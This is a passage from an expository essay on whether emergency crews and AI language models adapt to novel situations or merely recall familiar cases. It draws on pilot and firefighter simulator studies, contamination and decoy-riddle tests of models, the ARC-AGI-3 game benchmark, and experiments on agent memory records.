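The transfer figure is less certain than the other two. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of a difference between the groups is 15 × √(2/30), or about 3.9. The 95 percent interval for transfer then runs from about −1 to 15, so the course may not have helped with novel cases. The other two figures are too large to be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true transfer of 7 points, the trainer would need about 72 officers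 in each group.

Whether the course is worth running depends on which emergencies the officers will meet. Suppose that none of them will be familiar and that a proportion *d* will be decoys. The average benefit is then

7(1 − d) − 18d = 7 − 25d

which falls to zero when *d* is 0.28. If more than 28 percent of these emergencies look like a case from the course but need something else, the officers would be better off without it. If instead every emergency is either familiar or a decoy, the break-even point is 58 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the sum treats all mistakes as equally costly, though sending a crew into the wrong building is worse than sending for help too early.

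### Pilots

No experiment on working emergency crews seems to have included every part of this test, but some have included the most important ones. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and published the results in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, summarises their paper. When the emergencies matched those in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly every time. When the same emergencies arose in ways training had not covered, pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

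The perfect scores on the practised versions therefore did not predict the pilots' later trouble. The emergencies had not changed, so the pilots still needed the responses they knew, but they had trouble recognising the problem, a step Geven thought the drills left out. In the terms of the table above, these were neither decoys nor fully novel cases, and a pilot who fails to recognise the problem has no chance to show whether they could adapt. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise.

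Dutch researchers tested that advice in 2018 on 20 airline pilots, in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller airplane, a type largely unfamiliar to them. The researchers split the pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, and each pilot flew 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. For the control group, the researchers announced the failure in advance and often repeated the same run. Pilots in the other group knew only that something would go wrong, and the kind of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. After these pilots first attempted each problem, the researchers told them what had failed and how to respond. Both groups flew for about half an hour, but the pilots with varied practice generally took longer to work out what was wrong.

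For the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport with a short runway. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, the left one faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately, but not a landing with both. Below about 80 knots, the controls cannot keep this airplane straight against the thrust of one strong engine. Pilots naturally add power when speed falls, which makes the problem worse. A pilot has to land fast or come down steeply with little power, and can also even out the thrust of the two engines.

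Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten controls (p = .002). Four controls came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three controls responded to a loss of control by adding power. At 80 knots, near the end of the flight, the controls had the working engine at 56 percent of full throttle on average, while the pilots with varied practice had it at 19 percent. Annemarie Landman, one of the researchers, described the skill to Inside Science as adjusting "your idea of the world to what the world actually is."

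The researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that slowly began to read too low. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the controls took 136, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .262). So varied practice seems to have taught them how uneven thrust works in a way they could apply to a new combination, but not how to cope with surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest general benefit.

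The successful pilots responded to what had changed and resisted the habit of adding power, which meets two of the three conditions. Nobody tested the third by asking them what would have changed their plan. The result is also limited because the test came soon after the practice. Three pilots with varied practice had briefly lost control during it, which may have taught them more than the variety did, although the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded. All the pilots flew the runs themselves, so people who only read varied cases may not gain as much.

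Long experience is not a reliable substitute for varied practice. Hancock and colleagues describe research in which some pilots with fewer flight hours drew on their past to manage an unexpected event, while some with more hours did not. The kind of experience may matter more. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* summarises a Chinese study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. Test pilots encounter unusual airplane behaviour in their work, but employers also select them for skill, so the study cannot show whether experience or selection explains the difference.

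### Firefighters in a new building

Michael Baumann, Carol Gohm and Bryan Bonner studied trainee firefighters for *Phased Training for High-Reliability Occupations* (2011). According to Medical Xpress' *Current training programs may not prepare firefighters to combat stress* (2011), the trainees first repeated a drill in a six-storey building with one room per floor, and reported less stress and fewer performance problems as they went on. When they moved to a two-storey building with several rooms per floor, their stress returned to its level before training.

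Some of the trainees' calm had evidently come from knowing the building. Baumann thinks they had learned to predict one scenario, and that learning general principles would have let them predict many. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not compare trainees who had learned principles with trainees who had not. Stress is also an indirect measure of adaptation, because a firefighter who feels more alert in a strange building may make better decisions there. A building with several rooms on a floor may be more frightening in itself, so a fuller test would include a group that starts in that building.

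Ordinary training provides few chances to test whether people have adapted or only remembered. *Stress of Silence*, an article on training for firefighters in distress, describes most live-fire training buildings as bunker-like, with little variety in what can happen inside. It cites research in which firefighters carried out learned responses without noticing small differences in the situation. Baumann and his colleagues recommend adding desktop computer simulations, which cannot reproduce the heat but can present a different building each time.

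### From the simulator to the job

Even a good result in a simulator may not carry over to real flights. Hancock and colleagues describe a course that taught 19 pilots a three-step routine for recovering from a shock. They first relax by sitting back and breathing deeply, then say aloud what they see, hear, feel and smell, and finally question their information and assumptions. After the training, the pilots handled unexpected events better and said they intended to use the routine. At follow-up, only a small percentage had used it when something unexpected happened on a real flight.

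Airline accidents are so rare that the accident figures may never show whether a training method improves safety, so researchers rely on simulators and on what pilots report afterwards. Few of these pilots used the routine, perhaps because the course was short and some of the colleagues they flew with had not taken it.

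## Testing whether language models adapt or recall

A trainer can list every case a class of firefighters has studied and write test cases that differ from all of them. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it was trained on trillions of words that its developers seldom publish. In other respects, a model is easier to test than a person. An examiner can ask it the same question in ten separate conversations, none of which affects the others, and can change a single word to see what difference that makes.

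Researchers use six main methods. The table applies each of them to Flight 232, with invented examples.

| Method | How it might work for Flight 232 | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination check | Give the model half of a sentence from the accident report and ask for the rest. | A model that cannot finish the sentence may still know what the crew did. |
| Paraphrase | Describe the flight in other words. | The model may recognise the story anyway. |
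| Fictitious twin | Change the airline, the cities, the names and the numbers. | The remembered answer, steering by throttle, is still right. |
| New names | Call the throttles "torbs" and explain what each one does. | The model may simply translate the new name back into the old one. |
| Decoy | Leave one hydraulic system working, so that the pilots can still use their normal controls. | A model that rejected every familiar answer would also pass. |
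| New environment | Put the model in charge of an unknown machine, without instructions. | The model may do worse, or better, where knowledge of a field matters. |

### Has the model seen the question before?

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a milder problem, in which the data contain many questions of the same kind. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by habit. This resembles routine expertise in people, and it is hard to detect because the model has not copied anything.

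Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects that developers often use to compare models. They flagged a question if the results contained much of its wording and the correct answer, which was true of 13.8 percent. This figure is at best a rough guide to how many of the questions were in models' training data, since a question on the web may not have reached that data, and the search will have missed some pages that did.

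They also tested six models by hiding one of the wrong answers to each question and asking for its exact text. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but not which wrong ones the examiner made up. On average, the models reproduced the hidden answer word for word 14 percent of the time. When the researchers instead hid a long word in the question, the models supplied it 47 percent of the time. Reddy and Karmakar combine this second test with a looser version of the first and conclude that 72.5 percent of the questions show signs of memorisation. That figure is probably too high, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

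For the paraphrase test, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions in two ways, once in different words and once with the main names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent on the originals to 56.4 percent on the reworded questions and 54.5 percent on those with descriptions. A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain. GPT-4o did better on the questions it had reworded, and one model scored 29 percent on the originals, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected its answers. In any case, a paraphrase can only show whether a model depends on the wording.

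Testing models on events that have not happened yet ensures that they cannot recall the outcomes. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. The projects had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money. However, a model could do well by recalling what kinds of project usually attract money.

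### The same problem with a different surface

A fictitious twin is a problem with the same structure as the original but different surface details. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties and people's ages stayed within a human lifespan. The model receives the article with the question, so it doesn't need outside knowledge.

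All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. The study's headline figure of 15.7 points comes from one small model on one kind of question. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores, and fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. This drop raised its error rate by about 80 percent, from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

Only 1 to 3 percent of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions gave the real fact instead of the one in the invented article. Familiarity seems to help in some less direct way. Perhaps well-known names make it easier to keep track of who did what, in which case the gap reflects the difficulty of unfamiliar names more than recitation. Extra reasoning did not close the gap. For one model, it was 3.1 points with brief reasoning and 4.4 points with long reasoning.

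The researchers also tried replacing only some of an article's details with invented ones. Accuracy fell until about half the details were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. If emergencies work the same way, a crisis that partly matches a famous case may be more dangerous than one that matches none.

Renaming a familiar operation is a simpler change. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) renamed XOR, a standard operation in logic whose result is "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. They called it ZENT, supplied the definition, and had five models work through chains of such operations. On chains of five steps, no model did significantly worse with ZENT than with XOR. A new name seems to do little harm if the model has a definition.

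Rarer operations caused more trouble. On eight-step chains, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 94.5 percent right with common operations, 96 percent with the renamed XOR and only 66.5 percent with the rarer ones. Familiar logic could also mislead models, which is negative transfer on a very small scale. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 14 wrong answers on one of the rarer operations in two-step chains, and all 14 were the answers that plain "and" would have produced.

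Nwadike and colleagues argue that a correct final answer is too little evidence, so examiners should also judge the steps a model writes before it. But in the experiment above, Rao and colleagues found 31 seven-step problems on which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every step correctly and then gave the wrong answer. When they showed it the same steps in a new conversation, it gave the right answer every time. An examiner who marked only the steps would have passed all 31, even though pilots or crew in an emergency have to act on the answer.

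### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) used 30 pairs like this, each made up of a real riddle from the internet and a decoy with a few words changed so that the plain answer is correct.

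The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, each time in a new conversation. They requested one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model marked the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them nearly always agreed. The researchers also invited 100 adults to Princeton University to answer three riddles and three decoys in writing, with no time limit. They left out the answers of people who already knew a riddle.

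To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle's words and asked it to reproduce the rest exactly. The first column of figures shows how often each model got the rest nearly word for word.

| | Riddles recited | Real riddles solved | Decoys solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
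| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| **All nine models** | | **84.9%** | **50.7%** |
| **100 people** | | **50.5%** | **80.5%** |

The people and the models made opposite mistakes. Models had looked for a trick that was not there in 90.8 percent of the decoys they missed, while people had taken the question literally in 57.6 percent of the real riddles they missed.

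Models that could recite more riddles solved more of the real ones. Fascendini and colleagues also compared the models riddle by riddle, scoring how closely each reproduced the original text. A rise of one standard deviation in that score raised the odds of solving the riddle by 43 percent and cut the odds of solving its decoy by 24 percent. A model that would otherwise solve a decoy half of the time would then solve it about 43 percent of the time. Accurate memory similarly hurt the doctors who misdiagnosed patients after reading a Wikipedia entry, because it made them worse at cases that only looked like the one they had read about.

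The contrast with people is less clean than it looks in the table. The researchers excluded anyone who knew the real riddles, but many of those riddles were familiar to the models. People also preferred plain answers throughout, and someone who took every question literally would do well on decoys without any flexibility. Still, people did adjust, looking for a trick in 63 percent of the real riddles and 12 percent of the decoys. The corresponding figures for the models were 83 and 50 percent.

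The study doesn't prove that models cannot adapt, for two reasons. First, the researchers left extended reasoning off for all nine models, so none of them worked through a question at length before answering. The misled doctors recovered when they had to review the findings systematically, and models might too, although the MemoReason result is a reason not to assume so. Second, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86 percent of the decoys, slightly more than the people did. A model can apparently memorize a case without misapplying it. It is unknown why this model avoided the mistake, but the answer might also help people who train others on famous cases.

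### Games that nobody has played before

Whereas decoys start from something familiar, the ARC Prize Foundation tries to design tests of general intelligence for AI that don't build on anything familiar. Its first two tests consisted of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few coloured grids how to transform another. Every puzzle was different, and the foundation kept the official ones private. Even so, the designers came to believe that leading models had been trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write millions of new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on them. In one official run, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for the colours although it hadn't been told the code.

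*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a replacement made up of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is told only that this is a game and the aim is to win, and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine its rules in new ways.

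The designers also tried to measure novelty. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. They keep 110 of the 135 games private, and chose these to be harder and to work differently from the public ones.

A model scores well by learning quickly. If a typical successful player needed *h* actions for a level and the model needed *a*, the model's score for that level is

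(h/a)²

with a cap on how much it can gain by beating the players. A model that takes 100 actions where people took ten therefore scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing.

The human baseline comes from nearly 500 members of the public, who played in supervised sessions in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. The foundation says people can solve all of the games, meaning at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that all ten players completed and another that only two of 14 completed. The baseline for a level is the median among players who finished it, so an average member of the public would score well below 100 percent.

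In March 2026 the best models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4 percent and GPT-5.4 at 0.2 percent. ARC Prize then studied 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and spent their moves following the familiar game's rules. Johnson's advisers made a similar mistake when they treated Vietnam as another Korea.

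Early success could make matters worse. In one game, Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did but still finished the first level, which was forgiving enough to allow the mistake. The model carried the misunderstanding into the second level, where it mattered, and never recovered.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that in September 2026 the model scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

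- In the Standard setup, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra had to choose what to write down after each move. Its notes were all that it carried forward.
- In the Provider Adapter setup, OpenAI's own system kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long.

| How much reasoning the testers allowed | Standard | Provider Adapter |
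|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, it did almost perfectly at every reasoning setting. When it had to rely on notes, the amount of reasoning made a large difference, and even the best result was far lower. Losing what it had already worked out therefore probably explains much of its weaker performance in the Standard setup. A commander who takes over with only a written handover has the same difficulty.

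In the Provider Adapter run at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even if a model could finish the games. Astra wrote out the rules of each game in a compact shorthand and planned its moves from them, rather than trying everything. In another setup that also let it run programs, it wrote one to find its way through a maze, then added others when the game introduced combat and moving guards. By the criterion in the last section, Astra responded to what had changed.

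The organisers do not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. Their games are closed worlds with fixed goals, and they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Fires, epidemics and enemies do not behave like that. Astra could reason for as long as it liked between moves, and a mistake only meant taking some extra actions. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, since anyone could play the published ones. The test games would then be closer to its training than they appear, although the unpublished games work differently. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it, and in fewer steps than most people.

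### Problems with no known answer

The designers of Astra's games knew the solutions, but no model can have read the answer to a scientific question that nobody has yet answered. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions an example that the physicist Steve Hsu published in late 2025, in which an automated system discovered a new result in quantum physics. The system was built on models that reason at length before answering.

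Models trained on human writing can therefore help produce something that no human wrote. Some of the parts must have come from the literature, but combining known parts in new ways can count as adaptation.

Theoretical physics also allows many attempts, unlike a crisis. A system can try a thousand approaches, discard those that fail a check, and publish one that passes, without anyone counting the failures. At Mann Gulch, Dodge had a few seconds to light his fire and couldn't find out beforehand whether it would work.

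### What is known about emergencies

Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *RESPONSE*, compared disaster advice from GPT-4 with advice from members of the public. They showed people photographs of floods, fires and other incidents and asked them to name the main problem and write what to do at once, after a week and after a month, in no more than 15 words. GPT-4 then answered questions based on the same incidents, under the same limit, and 50 other people compared the two sets of answers.

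For immediate action, the judges preferred GPT-4's advice in 37 percent of cases and the human advice in 57 percent. For action a week later, they preferred GPT-4's advice by 58 percent to 40. The study calls the first figure "37% human-evaluated correctness", but it measures only how often the judges preferred the model's advice to an amateur's. The errors are more informative than the score. Asked what to do first after a river flood had cut off transport, GPT-4 told people to seek higher ground, which is standard flood advice but did not address the loss of transport.

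These figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026. Even with a newer model, the test would reveal little about adaptation, because it used common kinds of disasters. Standard advice is often right for a flood, and the test had no decoys to show when a model was just repeating that advice.

In a real crisis, the situation also changes while people respond to it. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, using about 200,000 social media comments from the uprising that brought down the government of Bangladesh in 2024. They divided seven weeks into five phases, from the first protests through an internet blackout and the fall of the government to a flood. The task was to label each comment as positive, negative or neutral. This was often difficult, for example when someone wrote "what a matter of pride" under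 a report about corruption.

The researchers trained four small language models on comments from the first month and tested them on the rest. The best model had scored 74.7 percent when trained and tested on all phases together, but it scored only about 54 percent on the later phases when trained on the first month alone. The four models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, dropped by 19 to 28 points out of 100. The people, websites and language had hardly changed, but the meaning of what people wrote had. Public sentiment also shifted abruptly, most of all when the government fell, which would leave a system little time to adjust.

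Some of the loss may be because the models tested on later phases had much less to learn from, since most of the comments date from after the first month. The researchers also tried larger models, training two on the comments and only prompting the rest. One of the two trained models did best of all when the test mixed every phase, at 78.4 percent. But the researchers did not run the test of later phases on any of the larger models, and none of the models, large or small, had to make a decision. The study shows that a system fitted to the start of a crisis can be wrong by the end, and that an ordinary test, which mixes comments from every phase, will hide this.

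An examiner could build a more direct test by combining these methods with the familiar, novel and decoy cases from the last section. The examiner could take accident reports published after a model's training ended, change the names, alter one important detail in some versions, and run the model's decisions in a simulator to see whether they worked. This would be much cheaper than testing people, because an examiner can run a model through each emergency thousands of times.

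### Are models confined to what is common?

Some sceptics think that tests like these will always find the same limit. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026), published in *Strategy Science*, argues that language models are built to find patterns in text and favour the most frequent ones. In training, common patterns shape a model's parameters more than rare ones do. When the model writes, the software picks each word from the few that the model rates most likely, so the text rarely contains the unusual combinations from which new ideas tend to start. McBride concludes that models are excellent at expressing what is widely known, but that the way they work puts breakthroughs in science and strategy out of their reach.

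Several results fit the first half of this argument. Models did better with real names than with invented ones, most still applied a famous riddle's trick to a version from which researchers had removed it, and Claude Sonnet 4 replaced a rare logical operation with a common one. Models do favor what they have seen often, which is dangerous when a situation looks like a well-known case.

Astra's mastery of games it had never seen and the new result in quantum physics both count against the conclusion. The argument goes wrong in moving from words to ideas, because a new idea need not contain any improbable words. Each line of a proof can follow naturally from the one before, and the proof can still reach a new result. Spiro made the same point about people, writing that the ingredients of a novel response are often not novel. McBride's account of training is also incomplete. Developers now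 train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards answers that work, however rare they are.

A narrower form of scepticism holds up better. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can take over work in fields where they have been trained on enough text and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. Astra went somewhat beyond this, because it could not have learned the games' rules from text, although each game did show clearly when it had won a level. Csaszar (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a reply in the same journal issue as McBride's paper, similarly argues that AI can do business strategy if people make strategy verifiable.

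Kahneman and Klein set much the same conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a regular environment and quick, clear feedback. Some emergencies can meet them. A pilot can find out within minutes in a flight simulator whether a way of landing a damaged airplane works, as far as the simulator resembles the airplane. President Johnson's decision about Vietnam could not have met them, because its results took years and nobody could run the war again with a different choice.

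Where a check exists, a model that improves by using it is no longer learning only from what other people wrote. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 models trained mainly to predict text still did poorly on the foundation's first puzzles, from 2019, while models that reason at length before answering did well. The comparison is imperfect, since the reasoning models also spend much more computing time on each answer and may have trained on similar puzzles. But developers usually produce reasoning models by adding practice to training on text. If practice accounts for much of the difference, the best results in this section, Astra's games and the discovery in physics, are weak evidence of how far a model could get by reading alone.

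## Giving AI agents the records of earlier attempts

Researchers test how a record of an earlier attempt affects an *AI agent* by running the same model on the same new task with and without the record. This is easy to do, whereas nobody can take one accident report out of a trained model to see how the model would manage without it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time while other software carries out each action and reports the result.

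### How a record reaches an agent

*Agent memory* is a store of records of earlier attempts that an agent can consult during a new task. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) used a typical system in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*. In one task, the agent has to put a bowl on a fridge in a simulated house, which it explores by typing commands.

1. The software logs the attempt, including what the agent thought, typed and saw. A log usually runs to 20 to 50 turns.
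2. It stores the log whole, or has a language model distil it into about three pieces of advice, such as to check countertops and tables first because portable objects are usually there.
3. When a new task arrives, the software compares its wording with the stored records and retrieves the closest.
4. It places that record before the model, which reads it along with the new instructions and starts work.

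Some systems compare texts by the words they share. Others use a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If the lists for two texts are *u* and *v*, their similarity is

Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

which equals 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. Both methods measure how alike two descriptions are, and neither checks whether the same actions would work.

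The model's parameters do not change during this process. Only the text of the earlier attempt remains when the next task begins, so the model reads a record of its own work much as it would read a record of someone else's.

This arrangement allows a cleaner experiment than any with people. Gick and Holyoak had to compare different students, because nobody can unread a story about a fortress. An agent can attempt one task twice from the same starting state, and the benefit of its records is

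ΔP = P(with records) − P(without records)

where P is its performance. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from October, adds that both runs need the same model, tools and computing time, or the gain may come from something other than the record. It also separates four ways in which a record can fail. The software may lose it, store it but not retrieve it, retrieve it for a model that ignores it, or supply it to a model that uses it and does no better.

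The survey distinguishes three levels of transfer, each harder than the last. At the first, an agent repeats a task for which it has a record, or a near copy of one. At the second, it faces an unseen variant from the same family, such as the same errand from another starting point. At the third, it has to apply a shared workflow or causal rule to a different task. An agent can succeed at the first level by copying, so testers have to keep duplicates and answers out of the tests of the other two.

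Many benchmarks of agent memory test none of these. They give a system a long conversation and check whether it can recall what somebody said. Newer ones, such as the one in *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting*, evaluate an agent as its store of records grows.

### New starting points and blocked routes

*Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests, mostly in simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to drive a two-armed robot on wheels up to a lift and press the call button. Astra looked through three cameras, wrote short programs to move the robot, and looked again. Without a record of an earlier attempt, it took an average of 1,025 seconds from one fixed starting point. The researchers then gave it the record of one successful attempt in three forms. The average fell to 878 seconds with a written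 summary and 851 with pictures added. Adding the exact commands and joint positions that went with each picture reduced it to 321. With only three trials per version, the small gains from the summary and the pictures could be chance.

Next they moved the robot to nine other starting points, between 10 and 100 centimetres away. At each point they ran one trial with the full record from the original spot and one without it. The record cut the average time by 58 to 63 percent, and Astra was faster with it at all nine points.

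Astra's behaviour in the fixed-start trials suggests how an agent can use records of earlier attempts. It set the robot's right arm to the same joint angles that had worked before, then used the current camera pictures to correct its approach, making shorter movements as it neared the button.

This was near transfer, with the same lobby, the same button and at most a metre's difference. All 30 fixed-start trials succeeded, including those without a record, so the record saved time on a task that Astra could already do. Files describing the robot's exact geometry and cameras, without a record, cut the time by 57 percent, almost as much as a full record of somebody using the robot. In a real lobby, with a different button, the simulated record halved the time, though again over only three trials.

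*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) made larger changes. Its robot moves through a simulated warehouse on 100 errands, such as finding every item of one kind, or visiting one item and then returning to the start. The records are secondhand because the agent did not produce them. They come from a planning program that knew the map and took nearly the shortest route. The same language model controlled the robot in every condition, and the researchers varied only the form of the record. The table shows the percentage of errands completed.

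| What the robot had, besides its last six steps | Start as in the record | New start, one record per errand | New start, four records per errand | New start, four records, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 15.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Whole records, with pictures | 95.3 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| The piece of a record that best matched the current view | 100.0 | 51.7 | 66.0 | 37.0 |
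| A written account of objects, landmarks and routes | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 17.3 |
| General advice on finding one's way | 15.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 4.3 |

A robot that started where the recorded attempt began could follow the record. When it started somewhere else, success with the whole records or the matching pieces fell by almost half. The written account worked equally well from either starting point, because the objects and aisles are in the same places wherever the robot starts.

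The written account did badly once the researchers blocked a passage that the records used. Robots with the account tried to enter the blocked passage in 80 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for robots without records. When robots tried the blocked passage, those with the account finished the errand in only 15 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for those with whole records or matching pieces. A record can therefore remain useful after one kind of change but not another, and a trainer who tests only one kind will miss the difference.

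Having more records helped only the robots that received matching pieces of them. With four records per errand, the software had more pieces to choose from but still supplied only one at a time, so the model had no more to read. Success fell when the researchers replaced half of the records with records from other errands. However, retrieving a record from the wrong errand did not always lower success. The software did this about two thirds of the time with a set of records chosen to be confusing and less than half the time with a set chosen to be irrelevant, yet success was no lower with the confusing set. The aisles are the same on every errand, so a record from a different errand can still apply. This fits Gentner's point that things that look alike often work alike.

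The model could not reason at length before each move and saw only its last six steps, so it may have forgotten a blocked passage soon after running into it. A model that could reason longer and take notes might recover more often.

### Successes that mislead

Records of successful attempts can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no records. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten logs for each new task, all of successful household tasks in the same kind of simulated house. A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, solved 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without logs and 20.1 percent with them. A larger version of the model fell from 87.3 to 69.4 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell from 78.4 to 59.7 percent.

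The logs covered relevant tasks and contained correct solutions, but they came from an earlier setup whose commands had a different form, and the agents copied the old commands. When the researchers rewrote 19 of 877 lines in the current form and changed nothing else, success rose to 82.1 percent for the small model and 88.1 percent for the larger one. Shortening the logs to about an eighth of their length helped the larger model recover more than half of the success it had lost but barely helped the small model, so the length of the logs was not the small model's main problem.

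With logs recorded in the current form, the small model solved 79.9 percent of tasks, more than it solved without logs. Whole logs also helped it with simple science experiments and helped the larger model plan trips under a budget. The harm came from a small mismatch in the text, like a checklist that names a switch that has since moved. The agents could not tell which lines were out of date.

*STRATA* (2026) describes a worse case, from a text simulation of school science tasks. A memory system retrieved the procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. The retrieved procedure acted as a decoy, although nobody had planted it. The remedy was to link each record to records with the opposite goal, so that the agent also received a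 warning. This serves the same purpose as teaching McCormick's 1972 flight alongside Flight 232. Average scores across the science tasks rose from 78.7 to 96.7.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents generally copy from records. When a new task closely resembles a recorded one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the recorded output. Errors in a record therefore pass into new work, and into later records if the system stores that work. The researchers also found that the results of later tasks can show which records are worth keeping, a check that few military lessons get.

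An agent's own notes can also mislead it within a single task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes agents that wrote down which way a control worked on one level of a game and carried the note into the next level, where the control was reversed.

### Whole logs against distilled advice

According to the October survey, giving an agent whole logs can hurt its performance on a later task where distilled advice does not, mainly if the agent could not already do the task. The survey bases this on an experiment by Hu, Long and Wang, whose finding is narrower.

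Their agent practised 200 examples of an easier task, such as putting a bowl somewhere, and then 200 of a harder one, in which the object also had to be clean. It stored a record after every attempt, successful or not. It then took 100 test tasks of the harder kind. For comparison, the researchers ran an agent that had practised only the harder task. They repeated the experiment in a simple grid world, where the harder task was to find a named object. The table shows the percentage of harder tasks solved.

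| Records in memory | House, whole logs | House, advice | Grid world, whole logs | Grid world, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 | 49 | 49 |
| Harder task only | 80.5 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Easier task, then harder task | 71.0 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |
| Effect of adding the easier task | −9.5 | +6.5 | −7.5 | +9.0 |

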